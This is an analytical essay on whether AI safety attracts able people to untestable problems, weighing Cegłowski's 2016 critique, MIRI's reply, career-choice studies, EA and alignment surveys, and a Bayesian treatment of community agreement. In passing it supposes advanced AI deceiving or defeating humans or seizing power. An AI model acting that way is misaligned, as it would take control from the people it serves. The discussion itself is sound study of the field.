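# Why talented people are drawn to abstract causes they cannot test, and whether AI safety is one

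## The argument and the terms it uses

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. Some critics object less to its individual claims than to how clever people come to believe them. They say that people who reason well are drawn to problems they can work on by reasoning alone, and that people working on such problems are seldom shown to be wrong. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made a much-repeated version of this objection in "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People," a talk he gave at a conference in Zagreb on October 29, 2016. He published the text on his website, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence* (2016). Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) brought it to new readers.

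### Cegłowski's talk

Cegłowski began with an unfounded fear from 1945. Before the first test of an atomic bomb, someone asked whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Two nitrogen nuclei forced together hard enough fuse into magnesium and an alpha particle and release 17.7 million electronvolts, so a fireball hotter than anything in the Earth's history might have started a self-sustaining reaction. Physicists at Los Alamos calculated that there was a satisfactory margin of safety and went ahead. Cegłowski said they could trust the result because the laws of nuclear reactions were simple and fairly well understood. He thought nobody had comparable laws for minds, and he likened the study of the mind to alchemy in the seventeenth century, when diligent experimenters lacked instruments precise enough to find what they needed.

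Cegłowski was criticizing an argument from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which he broke into six premises: thinking minds exist; brains are ordinary matter, which engineers could in principle copy in electronics; many other kinds of mind are possible, some far more intelligent than a human; computers are still far from their physical limits; an artificial mind would work at electronic speed; and, whatever its goals, it would want to improve itself. If all six hold, a machine that reached human level could redesign itself repeatedly in a very short time. Unless its designers had given it something close to human values, it would then pursue its own goals at human expense. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), a point-by-point reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, corrects the last premise, since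 Bostrom held only that self-improvement would be a useful step towards many goals.

Cegłowski divided his objections into inside and outside arguments, and explained the difference with a story in which people in robes and beads come to the door and announce that a UFO will arrive in two years. An inside argument addresses the claim itself, asking how they know and why a UFO would come here. An outside argument judges the belief by who holds it and what it does to them. The visitors live in a remote compound and speak in unison, so a sensible person sends them away, even if they have spent an hour answering every question. In support, Cegłowski cited the writer Scott Alexander, who had found one crackpot history after another convincing, although they contradicted each other, and concluded that he could not trust his own sense of being convinced.

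MIRI counted eleven inside arguments and eleven outside arguments in the talk. In the inside arguments, Cegłowski said that nobody could define intelligence well enough to say whether a machine could maximize it, and that complex minds probably have complex motives. He added that even someone as brilliant as Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier. MIRI answered that a machine with an internet connection could hire someone to catch the cat. Neither side had run an experiment, and Cegłowski's cats and Bostrom's machines were both thought experiments. In the outside arguments, Cegłowski said that belief in superintelligence works as a religion for atheists, makes young programmers responsible for the fate of the universe and gives the most credit to the most outlandish ideas. MIRI objected that arguments of this kind count as much against correct but unusual beliefs as against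 false ones.

Cegłowski placed his comparison with string theory among the outside arguments. String theory is a proposed account of the basic constituents of matter, and physicists dispute how much it matters that existing instruments cannot test its characteristic predictions. Cegłowski considered AI risk the programmers' equivalent, describing it as fun, interesting and "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". Boing Boing quoted the line in 2026 but stopped at "experiment". The four omitted words limit the claim to the machines of 2016, so it lapses, in whole or in part, once there are systems on which people can run relevant experiments. Omitting them makes it a claim about the subject itself, at any date.

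The comparison also fits oddly among the outside arguments, such as the one that believers behave like a congregation, because it is about the claim rather than the believers. Someone who had never met a believer could find out whether an experiment could check the claim. MIRI dismissed most of the outside arguments but took this one more seriously. It called the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI "a huge problem" and said it chose its research partly to reduce the risk of "building castles in the sky".

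### AI safety and the communities around it

AI safety covers a wide range of work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international list of research areas, includes assessing risk by testing AI systems, studying their effects on society and estimating the risk of losing control. It also includes specifying, designing and verifying trustworthy systems. Alignment is the part of the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Some people in the field define the whole field by its most dramatic concern. Cold Takes' *AI safety seems hard to measure* describes AI safety research as the attempt to design systems that will not aim to deceive, manipulate or defeat humans, even when they are capable enough to succeed.

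Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund whatever does the most good per unit of effort. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded its central organization at Oxford in 2011. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA press kit*, the movement looks for causes that are important, neglected and tractable, and its main ones are global health and development, animal welfare, biosecurity and AI safety. Global health and development received more than 60% of the grant money from associated organizations between 2012 and 2023. Many members also accept some form of longtermism, and many others reject it. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are the most important consideration, or a very important one, in deciding what to do.

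The rationalist community is the network around LessWrong, a web forum that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. Many early arguments about AI risk took shape there. Members care about thinking clearly and overcoming the biases that psychologists have found in human judgment. The community overlaps with effective altruism, though the Centre for Effective Altruism points out that many people belong to only one of the two.

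Critics often treat these groups and the research field as one thing. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) described the Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (AFP, published by eNCA, 2026) reported accusations of cult-like behaviour and alarmism. But concern about AI now extends well beyond both communities. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which summarized the scientific evidence on AI risks, had more than 100 expert contributors and an advisory panel with nominees from 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU. We may learn little about those people from a finding about the habits of LessWrong readers.

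### Four premises and a conclusion

Cegłowski never set his case out as a formal argument. He asked whether something about very smart minds leaves them open to conversion on AI risk, and let the jokes do much of the work. Put into steps, the charge runs as follows:

1. Able people favour problems that reward reasoning (the attraction premise).
2. Such problems give little empirical feedback, that is, few observations that can show a belief or method to be wrong, soon and clearly enough for people to correct it (the feedback premise).
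3. Without such feedback even able people drift into error (the error premise).
4. AI safety is such a problem (the membership premise).

Therefore an outsider should be less confident in the conclusions of AI safety researchers than the arguments alone would seem to warrant.

The conclusion follows from the other three premises alone. The attraction premise affects how much an outsider can infer from the number of able people who hold a belief. Their agreement is ordinarily some evidence that the belief is true, but it is much weaker evidence if they came to the subject because it suited their talents and stayed because nothing corrected them.

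Discounting the researchers' arguments also falls short of refuting them. A reader might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% before hearing the arguments and at 20% afterwards. On this reasoning, the reader should settle somewhere between the two, but the premises don't determine where. If another reader started at 50% and came down to 20% after hearing the same arguments, the same discount would push that estimate back up, since people who lack feedback can err towards complacency as well as alarm.

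### Abstract, vast and untestable

The charge is persuasive in large part because of three properties that often occur together in talk about AI risk. Each can occur without the others, and only one has much to do with feedback.

Pure mathematics is abstract, in that it is far removed from observation, yet mathematicians constantly correct each other because a proof either works or has a gap that someone can point to. Pandemic prevention is vast in scale, with millions of lives at stake, but testing sewage for viruses and vaccinating a city are not especially abstract, and researchers can measure how well much of this work succeeds. The prediction that a particular village will still have a school in 2080 is neither abstract nor vast, but it is untestable because it can be checked only once, too late for the forecaster to learn from the result. Birth rates and school budgets give some indirect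 evidence in the meantime, so "untestable" is a matter of degree.

Cegłowski's talk touches on all three. His distrust of long chains of reasoning concerns abstraction, and his remark about "enormous numbers multiplied by tiny probabilities" concerns scale. The remark refers to reasoning by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion people has an expected value of 8,000 lives, which would justify a great deal of effort. If the true chance is one in a billion, the expected value is eight lives. Large stakes cause no special trouble when people can measure the probability, as insurers do with house fires, but the calculation becomes unreliable when the stakes are enormous and nobody can tell one in a million from one in a billion.

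Abstraction can make an idea easier to correct. MIRI quoted Yudkowsky's advice to ask how one would build a safe system with unlimited computing power. Answering that question means simplifying an idea until it fits on a whiteboard, where a colleague can see that it is wrong. A proposal that refers only vaguely to existing algorithms gives critics nothing specific to check. Mathematicians rely on the same kind of correction. It catches mistakes in the reasoning, but it cannot reveal whether the idealized system resembles anything that anyone will build.

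### Insulation from evidence and insulation from critics

Cegłowski imagined thinkers who build "crystal palaces of thought", climb inside and pull the ladder up behind them. He was describing insulation from both evidence and critics. A group is insulated from evidence when observations that should change its beliefs do not occur, or when the group disregards them. For two years, nothing can contradict the UFO believers. If the sky is then empty and they choose a new date, they have disregarded the evidence. A group is insulated from critics when it seldom hears or answers informed people outside it.

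A shortage of evidence and a shortage of critics can each occur without the other. Engineers in a secret weapons laboratory learn at once whether a device works, though no outside physicist reads their reports. Philosophers face hostile reviewers all their lives when they write about free will, but no measurement is likely to settle the argument. The remedies also differ, since experiments supply evidence, while open publication and outside review bring in critics.

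Some people in AI safety have themselves criticized the field for relying too much on theoretical argument and for being insular. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organization FAR AI, draws on interviews with 17 specialists between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked about the community's mistakes, nine worried about the reliance on theoretical argument and eight about insularity. These numbers don't measure how common the worries are in the field, because the sample was small and informal and the interviewer asked specifically for mistakes.

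### What would count for and against each premise

A fair test of the attraction premise would look at what able people choose when pay, prestige and moral stakes are equal. The premise would be supported if they consistently preferred the more abstract problem, or if they tended to leave a field once the work turned to collecting data. Evidence that people chose AI safety for another reason would weaken it. *What is effective altruism?*, the movement's introduction, gives one such reason: an extra person does more good on a problem that others neglect, and neglected problems are almost by definition unconventional.

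In *EA Survey 2024 cause prioritization*, Pedersen and Moss analysed about 1,850 responses from the effective altruism movement and found that 35% of respondents called AI risks a top priority, while 30% said the same of global health and poverty. Highly engaged respondents rated AI risks higher, and global health lower, than less engaged ones did. Critics can point to that difference, while defenders can point to the small overall gap between AI and global health, a cause in which charities can run trials and count deaths. Pedersen and Moss looked at engagement, age and gender, among other things, but not at reasoning ability, so their results bear only indirectly on the premise that talented people are drawn to abstract causes.

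The premise that able people are drawn to problems with little feedback has obvious counterexamples. Chess and programming both reward reasoning, yet people find out within hours that they were wrong, because they lose the game or the program won't run. The premise would be better supported if the problems that attract able people were mostly slow ones, with disputes that last for decades because no observation favours either side. MIRI conceded most of the point for AI risk, but its explanation was the danger of testing rather than taste. Testing a sand castle is harmless, but testing an aeroplane may kill the pilot. Testing is most dangerous for existential risks, those that threaten humanity's survival, so people who work on them must rely heavily on argument and test whatever they safely can.

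The error premise is a claim about rates. It gains support if specialists who work without feedback are no more accurate than beginners, and just as confident, or if fields that relied on reasoning alone for a long time mostly proved wrong once they could be tested. It loses support if untested reasoning has a good record. The Los Alamos calculation is one success, but a single success is weak evidence about a rate, and the physicists were applying laws that others had already tested.

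The membership premise depends on whether claims in AI safety are falsifiable, meaning that they rule out some possible observation. The premise would look strong if researchers took a system's bad behaviour as proof of danger and its good behaviour as proof that it was hiding its aims, because nothing the system did could then count against their view. It would look weak if researchers ran experiments that could have gone either way, and dropped methods or lowered their estimates when the results went against them. The experiments would also have to bear on the right question, since a test of today's chatbot may be only a proxy, a measurable stand-in, for the behaviour of a far more capable system. The premise may also hold for some claims in the field and fail for others. Researchers can test whether a training method makes a given model lie less often, but they cannot test in the same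 way whether a machine much more intelligent than any human would try to seize power.

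## Why able people might prefer abstract problems

If able people do favour abstract problems, they might be drawn by the prestige of the work or simply like it. They might also believe that it takes brilliance, which they think they have, or find comfort in a field where failure doesn't show. Researchers have studied prestige and taste at length among lawyers, doctors and scientists, but hardly at all among people who work on AI risk. Most of the evidence therefore comes from people choosing jobs within a profession, which is only partly like choosing a cause.

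### Prestige

The sociologist Andrew Abbott proposed a general explanation in 1981, now known as the professional purity thesis. He argued that members of a profession most respect work that uses abstract knowledge that outsiders lack and little else, and look down on work mixed up with matters a layperson could handle. If he is right, lawyers will think more highly of a tax specialist who advises other lawyers than of a divorce lawyer. The divorce lawyer spends much of the day on a client's anger, money and childcare, while the tax specialist may see the same family's affairs only as a question about a statute.

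Lawyers' ratings of legal fields fit this prediction, but they also fit a simpler explanation. John Heinz and Edward Laumann asked Chicago lawyers to rate 30 fields of law. According to AcaWiki's *Honor among lawyers*, a summary of their findings, securities, tax and other corporate work ranked highest, and family law and divorce ranked lowest. Corporations are also richer and more powerful than most people getting divorced, so lawyers may just take on the standing of their clients, an idea sociologists call the client-type thesis.

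Heinz and Laumann also had a panel of experts describe each field. Fields that the experts considered intellectually challenging had more prestige, as Abbott would expect. But prestigious fields tended to offer less freedom of action, so gifted people don't seem to have been following their curiosity into them. Graduates of elite law schools didn't cluster in the prestigious fields either, and many went into low-prestige work such as civil liberties.

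Rebecca Sandefur's *Work and honor in the law* (2001) tested the two explanations using prestige judgements from a more recent sample of Chicago lawyers, and found partial support for both. The lawyers esteemed work that was free of non-legal considerations. They also ranked serving individuals, particularly those with little money or power, below serving large and wealthy organizations. Purity itself therefore seems to carry some prestige, at least in law. But the lawyers were rating fields, not choosing between them, and pure legal work does get feedback, since a court may correct a tax lawyer who misreads a statute.

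Medicine fits the purity thesis badly. *Swedish doctors choice of medical speciality and associations with cultural capital* (Olsson, Järnbert-Pettersson and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 399 former medical students of the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, 72% of whom replied. Of those who replied, 69% said surgery had high status, and only 6% said the same of laboratory specialties. If distance from patients and their troubles determined status, clinical chemists, who work with samples and numbers, should have ranked above surgeons. Surgeons also tend to learn fairly soon whether an operation has worked. Psychiatrists often wait much longer for a less certain answer, yet only 7% of the doctors gave psychiatry high status. A 2007 literature review, cited in *Sociological analysis of the medical field*, also found surgery at the top and psychiatry at the bottom.

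Liu (2020) argues in *Professional Impurities* that purity and status are less closely linked than Abbott supposed. Professional work can be impure in its expertise, jurisdiction (the boundary with other professions), clients, employing organizations, or politics. Some of these impurities lower a professional's status and others raise it. For example, a lawyer who becomes a minister's adviser takes on a great deal of non-legal work but probably gains status. Whether abstract work brings prestige therefore depends on the profession, and a critic of AI safety would have to show that it does in that field.

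### Taste

People may also choose abstract work because they like it. Economists often measure how much people value a feature of a job by how much pay they will give up for it. Industrial research suits this method because some companies let their scientists publish results and pursue their own questions, while others keep research secret and decide what their staff work on.

Comparing the salaries of scientists who may publish with those of scientists who may not doesn't reveal how much pay they give up to publish, because companies that allow publishing also tend to employ better scientists, who could earn more anywhere. Suppose a sought-after biologist is offered $80,000 by a company that allows publishing and $100,000 by one that forbids it, while a less sought-after biologist is offered $45,000 and $60,000. If the first takes the job that allows publishing and the second takes the one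 that forbids it, a salary survey will show the publishing scientist earning $20,000 more, even though both were offered less to work where they could publish.

Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, got around this by asking biologists about all the offers they had received, usually before they accepted one. The main sample had 66 biologists, most of them finishing postdoctoral fellowships, with 166 offers between them. In simplified form, the calculation was:

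log(salary) = baseline for this biologist + *b* × (1 if the job allows publishing, 0 if not) + other features of the job

The baseline accounts for whatever makes a biologist attractive to every employer, so *b* reflects only differences between offers to the same person. When Stern left the baselines out, *b* was 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With them it was −0.27, meaning that jobs with permission to publish paid about a quarter less. The biologists' own rankings fit this pattern, since only 16 of the 53 who ranked their offers put the best-paid one first for freedom to choose projects.

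The 25% figure is less solid than its frequent repetition suggests. More than nine in ten offers allowed publishing, so the estimate depends heavily on the few that didn't. When Stern dropped university jobs, the discount shrank and was only marginally significant. The 2004 journal version of *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* also concludes only that scientists pay to be scientists "conditional on perceived ability". The baselines reflect employers' opinions of a biologist, which may differ from the biologist's actual ability.

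Even so, they offer a rare chance to see whether people with more ability, or at least more apparent ability, have a stronger taste for science. In a preliminary analysis, Stern found that biologists with higher baselines were somewhat more likely to accept a job that allowed publishing, with a correlation of 0.24. Taste may explain this, but so may the fact that most of the credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it first, which gives the best researchers the most to gain from publishing.

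An average discount also hides large differences between people. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, surveyed more than 400 PhD students in science and engineering about their desire for independence, publishing and peer recognition, and their interest in basic research. Those who preferred a career in industry had less of this "taste for science", cared more about salary and resources, and were more interested in the later stages of turning research into something useful. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, asked more than 1,900 PhD candidates about to enter the job market how much extra pay they would need to give up publishing. Some would not do it for almost any amount, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would do it without extra pay. Candidates who thought themselves highly able, or who trained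 at top institutions, wanted more money to give it up.

*The Price of Silence*, by Sauermann and Roach, describes a related survey in which 1,400 junior life scientists gave the lowest salary they would accept in hypothetical jobs that differed in opportunities to publish. More able scientists again wanted higher salaries to give up publishing, because they cared more about it. Other scientists appeared to regard publishing as a burden.

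These findings offer some support for a link between ability and a taste for science, but not for a link between ability and a taste for problems that nobody can test. Basic research aims at understanding rather than a particular use. It includes string theory, but also the work of a biologist who spends three years finding out which protein switches on a gene, and whose favourite hypothesis may be refuted by a single experiment. Publishing lets rivals repeat the experiment and report that it doesn't work. Someone who takes a pay cut to do and publish such research is, if anything, more exposed to correction.

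### Do the ablest scientists choose basic research?

In *Industry or Academia, Basic or Applied?*, Agarwal and Ohyama (2012) come closer to testing whether ability leads people towards abstraction. They used National Science Foundation surveys of people with American doctorates and looked for signs of ability that predated each scientist's career: how quickly they had finished a first degree, how their PhD programme ranked, whether they had won a grant as a doctoral student, and how educated their parents were.

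Among 3,707 scientists in universities, those who had won a grant were 13 percentage points more likely to do basic rather than applied research. A higher-ranked PhD programme and a university-educated father also predicted basic research, though less strongly. Among 3,002 scientists in industry, most such factors made no detectable difference. The only exception was that people who had finished their first degree quickly were very slightly more likely to do applied work.

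Agarwal and Ohyama explain the contrast mainly by resources. American universities spent about $140,000 per basic scientist in 2003 and $60,000 per applied scientist. In industry, applied scientists had about $100,000 each and basic scientists $60,000. In their model, able scientists are matched with well-equipped positions, so the ablest scientists in universities go into basic research. Companies expect their basic and applied scientists to work together, so they have reason to want able people in both roles. If able people generally preferred abstraction, that should have shown up in industry as well. The surveys also found that university scientists in basic and applied research valued intellectual challenge in a job about equally, with average ratings of 3.86 and 3.87 on a scale from one to four.

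*Academia or Industry?*, a preliminary draft by Roach and Sauermann (2024), follows more than 3,000 graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics from their doctoral studies into full-time jobs. Those who went into industry differed from those who won tenure-track posts, which can lead to a permanent professorship, in the careers they had said they wanted before graduating, not in their ability. This contradicts the common belief that the best doctoral graduates stay in universities and the rest leave for industry. Among those who stayed, ability mattered a good deal and predicted who got a tenure-track post rather than a less secure one. Comparing only professors with the postdocs who failed to join them therefore makes academia seem to select for talent, because it leaves out the many equally able people who had already chosen to go elsewhere.

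ESMT Berlin's *Talented scientists and engineers join technology startups for love of the job* uses a survey that followed more than 2,000 science and engineering PhDs for nearly a decade. It reports that high-ability graduates in startups earned roughly 20% less than their peers in established firms. This is weaker evidence than Stern's because it compares different people. But it suggests that able people will accept lower pay for very concrete work, in companies that go bankrupt if they are wrong for long enough.

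All of this research also depends on how it measures ability. Boudou, who studies how firms hire scientists, suggests that academic productivity may be a poor guide to how well a scientist does in industry. If so, a study that measures talent by publications or the rank of a PhD programme will tend to find the most talented people in universities, in part because universities reward those things.

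### A reputation for brilliance

A field's reputation for needing exceptional minds can also attract people. In a study published in *Science* in 2015, the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie, the psychologist Andrei Cimpian and colleagues asked academics in 30 disciplines at American universities how much success in their subject depended on an innate talent that nobody can teach. The answers varied widely between fields, and philosophers and mathematicians were among those who put the most weight on such talent. Fields with a stronger belief in innate talent awarded a smaller share of their PhDs to women.

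The economists Donna Ginther and Shulamit Kahn replied in the same journal that the pattern mostly disappeared once they controlled for how mathematical each field was. Leslie and Cimpian disputed their analysis. The argument was about why women are scarce in some subjects, and settling it would do little to establish whether abstract problems attract able people. The original study measured what academics believed about talent and who earned doctorates, but not how talented anyone was. A reputation for brilliance might attract the most able students, or the most confident ones, while putting off others who are just as able. The belief was strong in philosophy and mathematics, the two most abstract subjects in the university, which is at least suggestive. However, mathematicians can be corrected by proofs while philosophers have no test as decisive, so a field's reputation for brilliance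 doesn't track how little feedback it offers.

Such a reputation seems to exist within AI safety. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, asked about 125 alignment researchers, on behalf of the company AE Studio, what single quality makes a person most effective, and then what they thought the community as a whole would answer. Respondents overestimated the value their colleagues placed on high intelligence by a factor of about 2.5, and underestimated the value placed on a strong work ethic, collaboration and people skills. Someone thinking of joining the field who asked these researchers what their colleagues valued would have got an exaggerated idea of how much intelligence mattered.

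### Enjoyment and shelter from failure

Some effective altruists have worried that people in their movement choose problems because the problems are fun. Their examples include theoretical AI safety, techniques for thinking more rationally, and infinite ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes when the amount of value at stake is infinite. It would be an odd coincidence if the most important problems were also the ones that clever people most enjoy discussing. A researcher would probably enjoy writing a paper on how much value a finite universe can hold more than helping to draft a state law on laboratory accidents, even though the law would probably be more useful.

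This can happen even if everyone is sincere. If nearly everyone gives interesting work slightly more attention than it deserves, those small biases add up. Status may add to the bias, since conceptual work that takes years can be more visible and better regarded than a project with a result due next month.

Others in the movement reply that they see little sign of too many people working on abstract problems. In the early 2020s, they roughly estimated that about one person worked full-time on infinite ethics and perhaps a few dozen on theoretical AI safety. One of the few philosophers to have studied infinite ethics for a doctorate left to work on AI policy at OpenAI. If enjoyment strongly influenced what people work on, effective altruism should have produced more infinite ethicists in over ten years. But counting jobs may miss the effect, because few people in the movement are paid to work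 on its causes. Members might favour theory more in the time they spend reading and arguing online, but nobody seems to have measured this.

A less flattering explanation than enjoyment, also from within these communities, is that grand and vague goals are comfortable because they carry less risk of clear, public failure. Someone who tries to get 10% more housing built in a town, or to launch a dating app, will find out whether it worked, and so will other people. Reducing the risk of human extinction sounds much more ambitious, but someone who attempts it may never find out whether they succeeded.

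Work on the safety of future machines may offer a special form of this comfort. When researchers find a flaw in a proposal for controlling a system that doesn't exist yet, they can add it to a list of open problems and feel they have made progress. Campaigners for a pause in AI development who find that their government is slow and disorganized can't set the problem aside in this way, because they need that government to act now.

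Researchers have several replies. One person can propose a safety scheme while another tries to break it, which makes failure visible enough to both. Some people enjoy quick, definite results and would find a housing campaign more pleasant than a decade of uncertainty. Funders often prefer technical projects whose success they can judge, so people who want a salary have a reason to avoid vague work. Critics can also easily invent a discreditable motive for any choice. For example, one could say that the housing campaigner was afraid of a larger problem and settled for one where progress was easy to see.

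Personality tests don't settle the matter. Alignment researchers in the AE Studio survey scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxiety and other negative emotions. That might attract them to work where they can't clearly fail. Berg and colleagues suggest instead that sensitivity to risk is part of what interests people in AI safety. The researchers also scored higher on openness, a trait that includes an interest in ideas, but the survey compared them only with the general public, and physicists or novelists might score higher too.

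### Who goes into AI safety

Two surveys from 2024 come closer to the people whom the critics have in mind. The survey that Pedersen and Moss analysed also asked effective altruists how far they agreed with various ideas. Four of these went together with giving AI risks a higher priority:

- The very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good.
- Low-probability, high-impact projects are worth supporting.
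- It is right to be roughly risk-neutral, which here means accepting a greater chance of achieving nothing if the expected value is high enough.
- Most of the expected value of the future lies in the experiences of digital minds or other non-biological beings.

People who gave AI risks a high priority were also more likely to disagree that the movement should defer to mainstream experts on most topics. The associations were moderate, but together they suggest someone rather like the person Cegłowski described, comfortable with tiny probabilities and unimpressed by conventional opinion.

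The pattern was also fairly specific to AI. The same ideas had a weaker connection with concern about other existential risks, and almost none with concern about biosecurity or nuclear security. Pandemics and nuclear war are vast problems too, so an attraction to vastness can't explain the difference. An attraction to abstraction might, since pathogens and warheads already exist, whereas people who fear the most dangerous AI systems think those systems have yet to be built.

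Changes over time point the other way. In 2015 global health and poverty was clearly the movement's top cause. The priority respondents gave to AI risks rose steadily after the survey began asking about them. It kept rising between 2022 and 2024, while agreement with longtermism fell by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. AI systems changed a great deal in those two years, and people who pay attention to evidence should respond to such changes.

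Alignment researchers showed little enthusiasm for theory in the AE Studio survey. Asked which research directions were promising, they favoured evaluations, which test what AI systems can do and how they behave, and interpretability, which studies what happens inside them. Next came methods for improving existing kinds of system. They were less keen on getting AI to solve the problem itself, and least keen on theoretical work such as designing provably safe systems. Nearly all of them had found the survey through posts on LessWrong, and most were under 30, so a taste for pure theory should have shown up among them if it existed anywhere in the field.

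Berg and colleagues suspected that researchers favored evaluations and interpretability because the work brought direct, measurable and prestigious progress in the short term, and they doubted that it was the best way to solve alignment. AE Studio had a stake in the question, because it pursues neglected approaches, most of which the survey would classify as theory. But if the suspicion is right, alignment researchers were earning prestige from concrete results by 2024, which is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from the purity thesis.

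### Attraction, persuasion and dropout

Both surveys questioned people at a single point in time. Highly engaged effective altruists wanted to give 38.9% of the movement's resources to longtermist causes, compared with 29.7% among the less engaged. For causes that help people in the near term, the figures were 29.6% and 45.8%. The gap alone doesn't show that the movement attracts people with a taste for remote problems, because at least three different histories could explain it.

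Suppose 30 of 100 newcomers put AI first and 70 put global health first, and a later survey finds AI in first place for about 45% of the highly engaged. Attraction, persuasion or dropout could each explain the rise. With attraction, nobody changed their mind, but 27 of the AI group and only 33 of the health group might have become deeply involved, which puts AI first for 27 out of 60. With persuasion, all 100 might have become involved and 15 of the health group come round to AI after hearing the arguments, which gives 45 out of 100. With dropout, all 100 might have become involved without anyone changing their mind, and 33 of the health group later left, which gives 30 out of 67.

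Of the three histories, only attraction directly supports the critics' premise that a certain kind of mind seeks out a certain kind of problem. If members were persuaded, the question is whether the arguments were good. Dropout would be more worrying for anyone who relies on the agreement of committed members, because some of the people who disagreed would have left before the survey. It could also distort the results on alignment research, because AE Studio could not have surveyed theorists who gave up on the field before 2024 and who might have called theory promising.

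Following the same people for several years can separate these possibilities. Roach and Sauermann did this in another study of academic careers, which followed 854 doctoral students in science and engineering, according to Lab Manager's *One-Third of PhDs Lose Interest in Academic Careers*. Inside Higher Ed reported that 55% of the students stayed interested in an academic career throughout, 25% lost all interest, 15% were never interested and 5% became more interested. A survey at the end alone would have found about 40% with no interest, but it could not have shown that most of them had once wanted an academic career, or why they changed. The study traced the change to shifts in what students wanted from a job, not to the shortage of academic posts.

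Like the survey of effective altruists, AE Studio's survey didn't measure ability. It covered personality, moral values, self-control and attitudes to risk, but included no grades or reasoning test. Many respondents in each may well be unusually clever, but we can't tell from the surveys whether the cleverest among them are the most attracted to AI risk, or to its more theoretical side.

Adding test scores would not be enough if everyone in the sample had already been selected for high scores. Olsson and colleagues found no association between Swedish doctors' choice of specialty and their school grades or admission test results. But Swedish medical schools admit only people with very good results, and 42% of the doctors with recorded grades were in the top band. Differences in ability may have little effect within such a group but a large effect on who gets into it. The same problem would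 affect a survey of alignment researchers, most of whom have probably done well in demanding degrees.

A better study would measure the abilities and interests of a large group of students before they had heard much about AI risk, then follow both those who went into AI safety and those who didn't. Roach and Sauermann's work on the careers of doctoral graduates is close to that design, but there seems to be no equivalent for AI safety.

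## When the appeal of a belief counts against it

If better studies showed that AI safety attracts people who would rather reason than measure, that would be evidence about the researchers. Whether it would also be evidence about AI depends on how the attraction affects their conclusions.

### Causes and reasons

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from. Guy Kahane's *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011) gives the example of Karl Marx, who may have had hidradenitis suppurativa, an agonizing skin disease that reputedly causes self-loathing. Someone has suggested that his views on alienation came from the disease. Even if the diagnosis is right, it has no bearing on whether wage labour alienates people. A critic of Marx has to find flaws in the reasons he gave. Kahane complains that writers in parts of the humanities also treat surprising guesses about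 the source of a view as established fact.

Still, the origin of a belief sometimes matters. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees gives no evidence of the room's temperature, although the room may well be at 20 degrees. A debunking argument is an attempt to show that a belief is similar, because people would hold it whether or not it were true. If they would, the fact that they hold it is no evidence either way.

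A debunker has to show that whatever caused a belief operates independently of whether the belief is true. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* points out that a purely causal explanation is incomplete if people came to the belief partly by recognizing that it was true, as competent mathematicians do. A mathematician might take up number theory out of vanity but accept a theorem because she has checked the proof, so her vanity is no reason to doubt the theorem.

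The attraction premise has the same gap. It explains which problems able people choose, but a debunking argument has to explain what they conclude. Someone who loves thinking about superintelligent machines could enjoy showing that such machines are harmless. Critics need to add that alarming answers are more satisfying than reassuring ones, or that people who reach reassuring answers leave the field. Both additions are plausible, since an alarming answer makes the work important and few people spend a career on a danger they consider imaginary.

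### What a community's agreement is worth

Most communities are more reliable than a stuck thermometer but still fallible. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how strongly their agreement supports a belief.

Imagine 1,000 unusual arguments, of which 100 are sound, so that each starts with a 10% chance of being sound. A community that loves clever arguments accepts 90% of the sound ones and 60% of the unsound ones, which makes 90 sound arguments and 540 unsound ones. An outsider who knows only that this community accepts an argument should put the chance that it is sound at 90 in 630, or about 14%. If the community accepted only 10% of the unsound arguments, it would accept 90 of each kind, and the chance would be 50%. In general, if a community accepts a share *s* of sound arguments and a share *u* of unsound ones:

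P(sound, given acceptance) = 0.1 × *s* / (0.1 × *s* + 0.9 × *u*)

| Community | Accepts if sound | Accepts if unsound | Chance that an accepted argument is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has reasons to resist the conclusion | 70% | 5% | 61% |
| Discerning | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Easily charmed | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| Accepts nearly everything | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Prefers bad arguments | 60% | 90% | 7% |

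Acceptance by the easily charmed community is still weak evidence that the argument is sound. The chance that it is sound falls below the original 10% only if the community likes unsound arguments more than sound ones, and a taste for abstraction alone would not cause that. The appeal of a belief therefore weakens the testimony of the people who hold it, but it is not evidence that the belief is false, since even an unsound argument can have a true conclusion.

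A large number of believers may add little evidence that a belief is true. If ten members of the easily charmed community judged an argument independently and all accepted it, the chance that it was sound would rise from 10% to about 86%. If they all accepted it because they share a taste and learned it from each other, their agreement would be hardly more evidence than one person's, and the chance would rise only to near 14%.

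### The 10⁵² future people

Dylan Matthews, then a journalist at Vox, made the best-known attempt to treat the appeal of AI risk as evidence against it. He attended the Effective Altruism Global conference at Google's campus in Mountain View, California, from July 31 to August 2, 2015. He had thought of effective altruists mainly as people who gave money to fight global poverty, but found them talking mostly about AI. NextBillion's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015) reprints the opening of his report.

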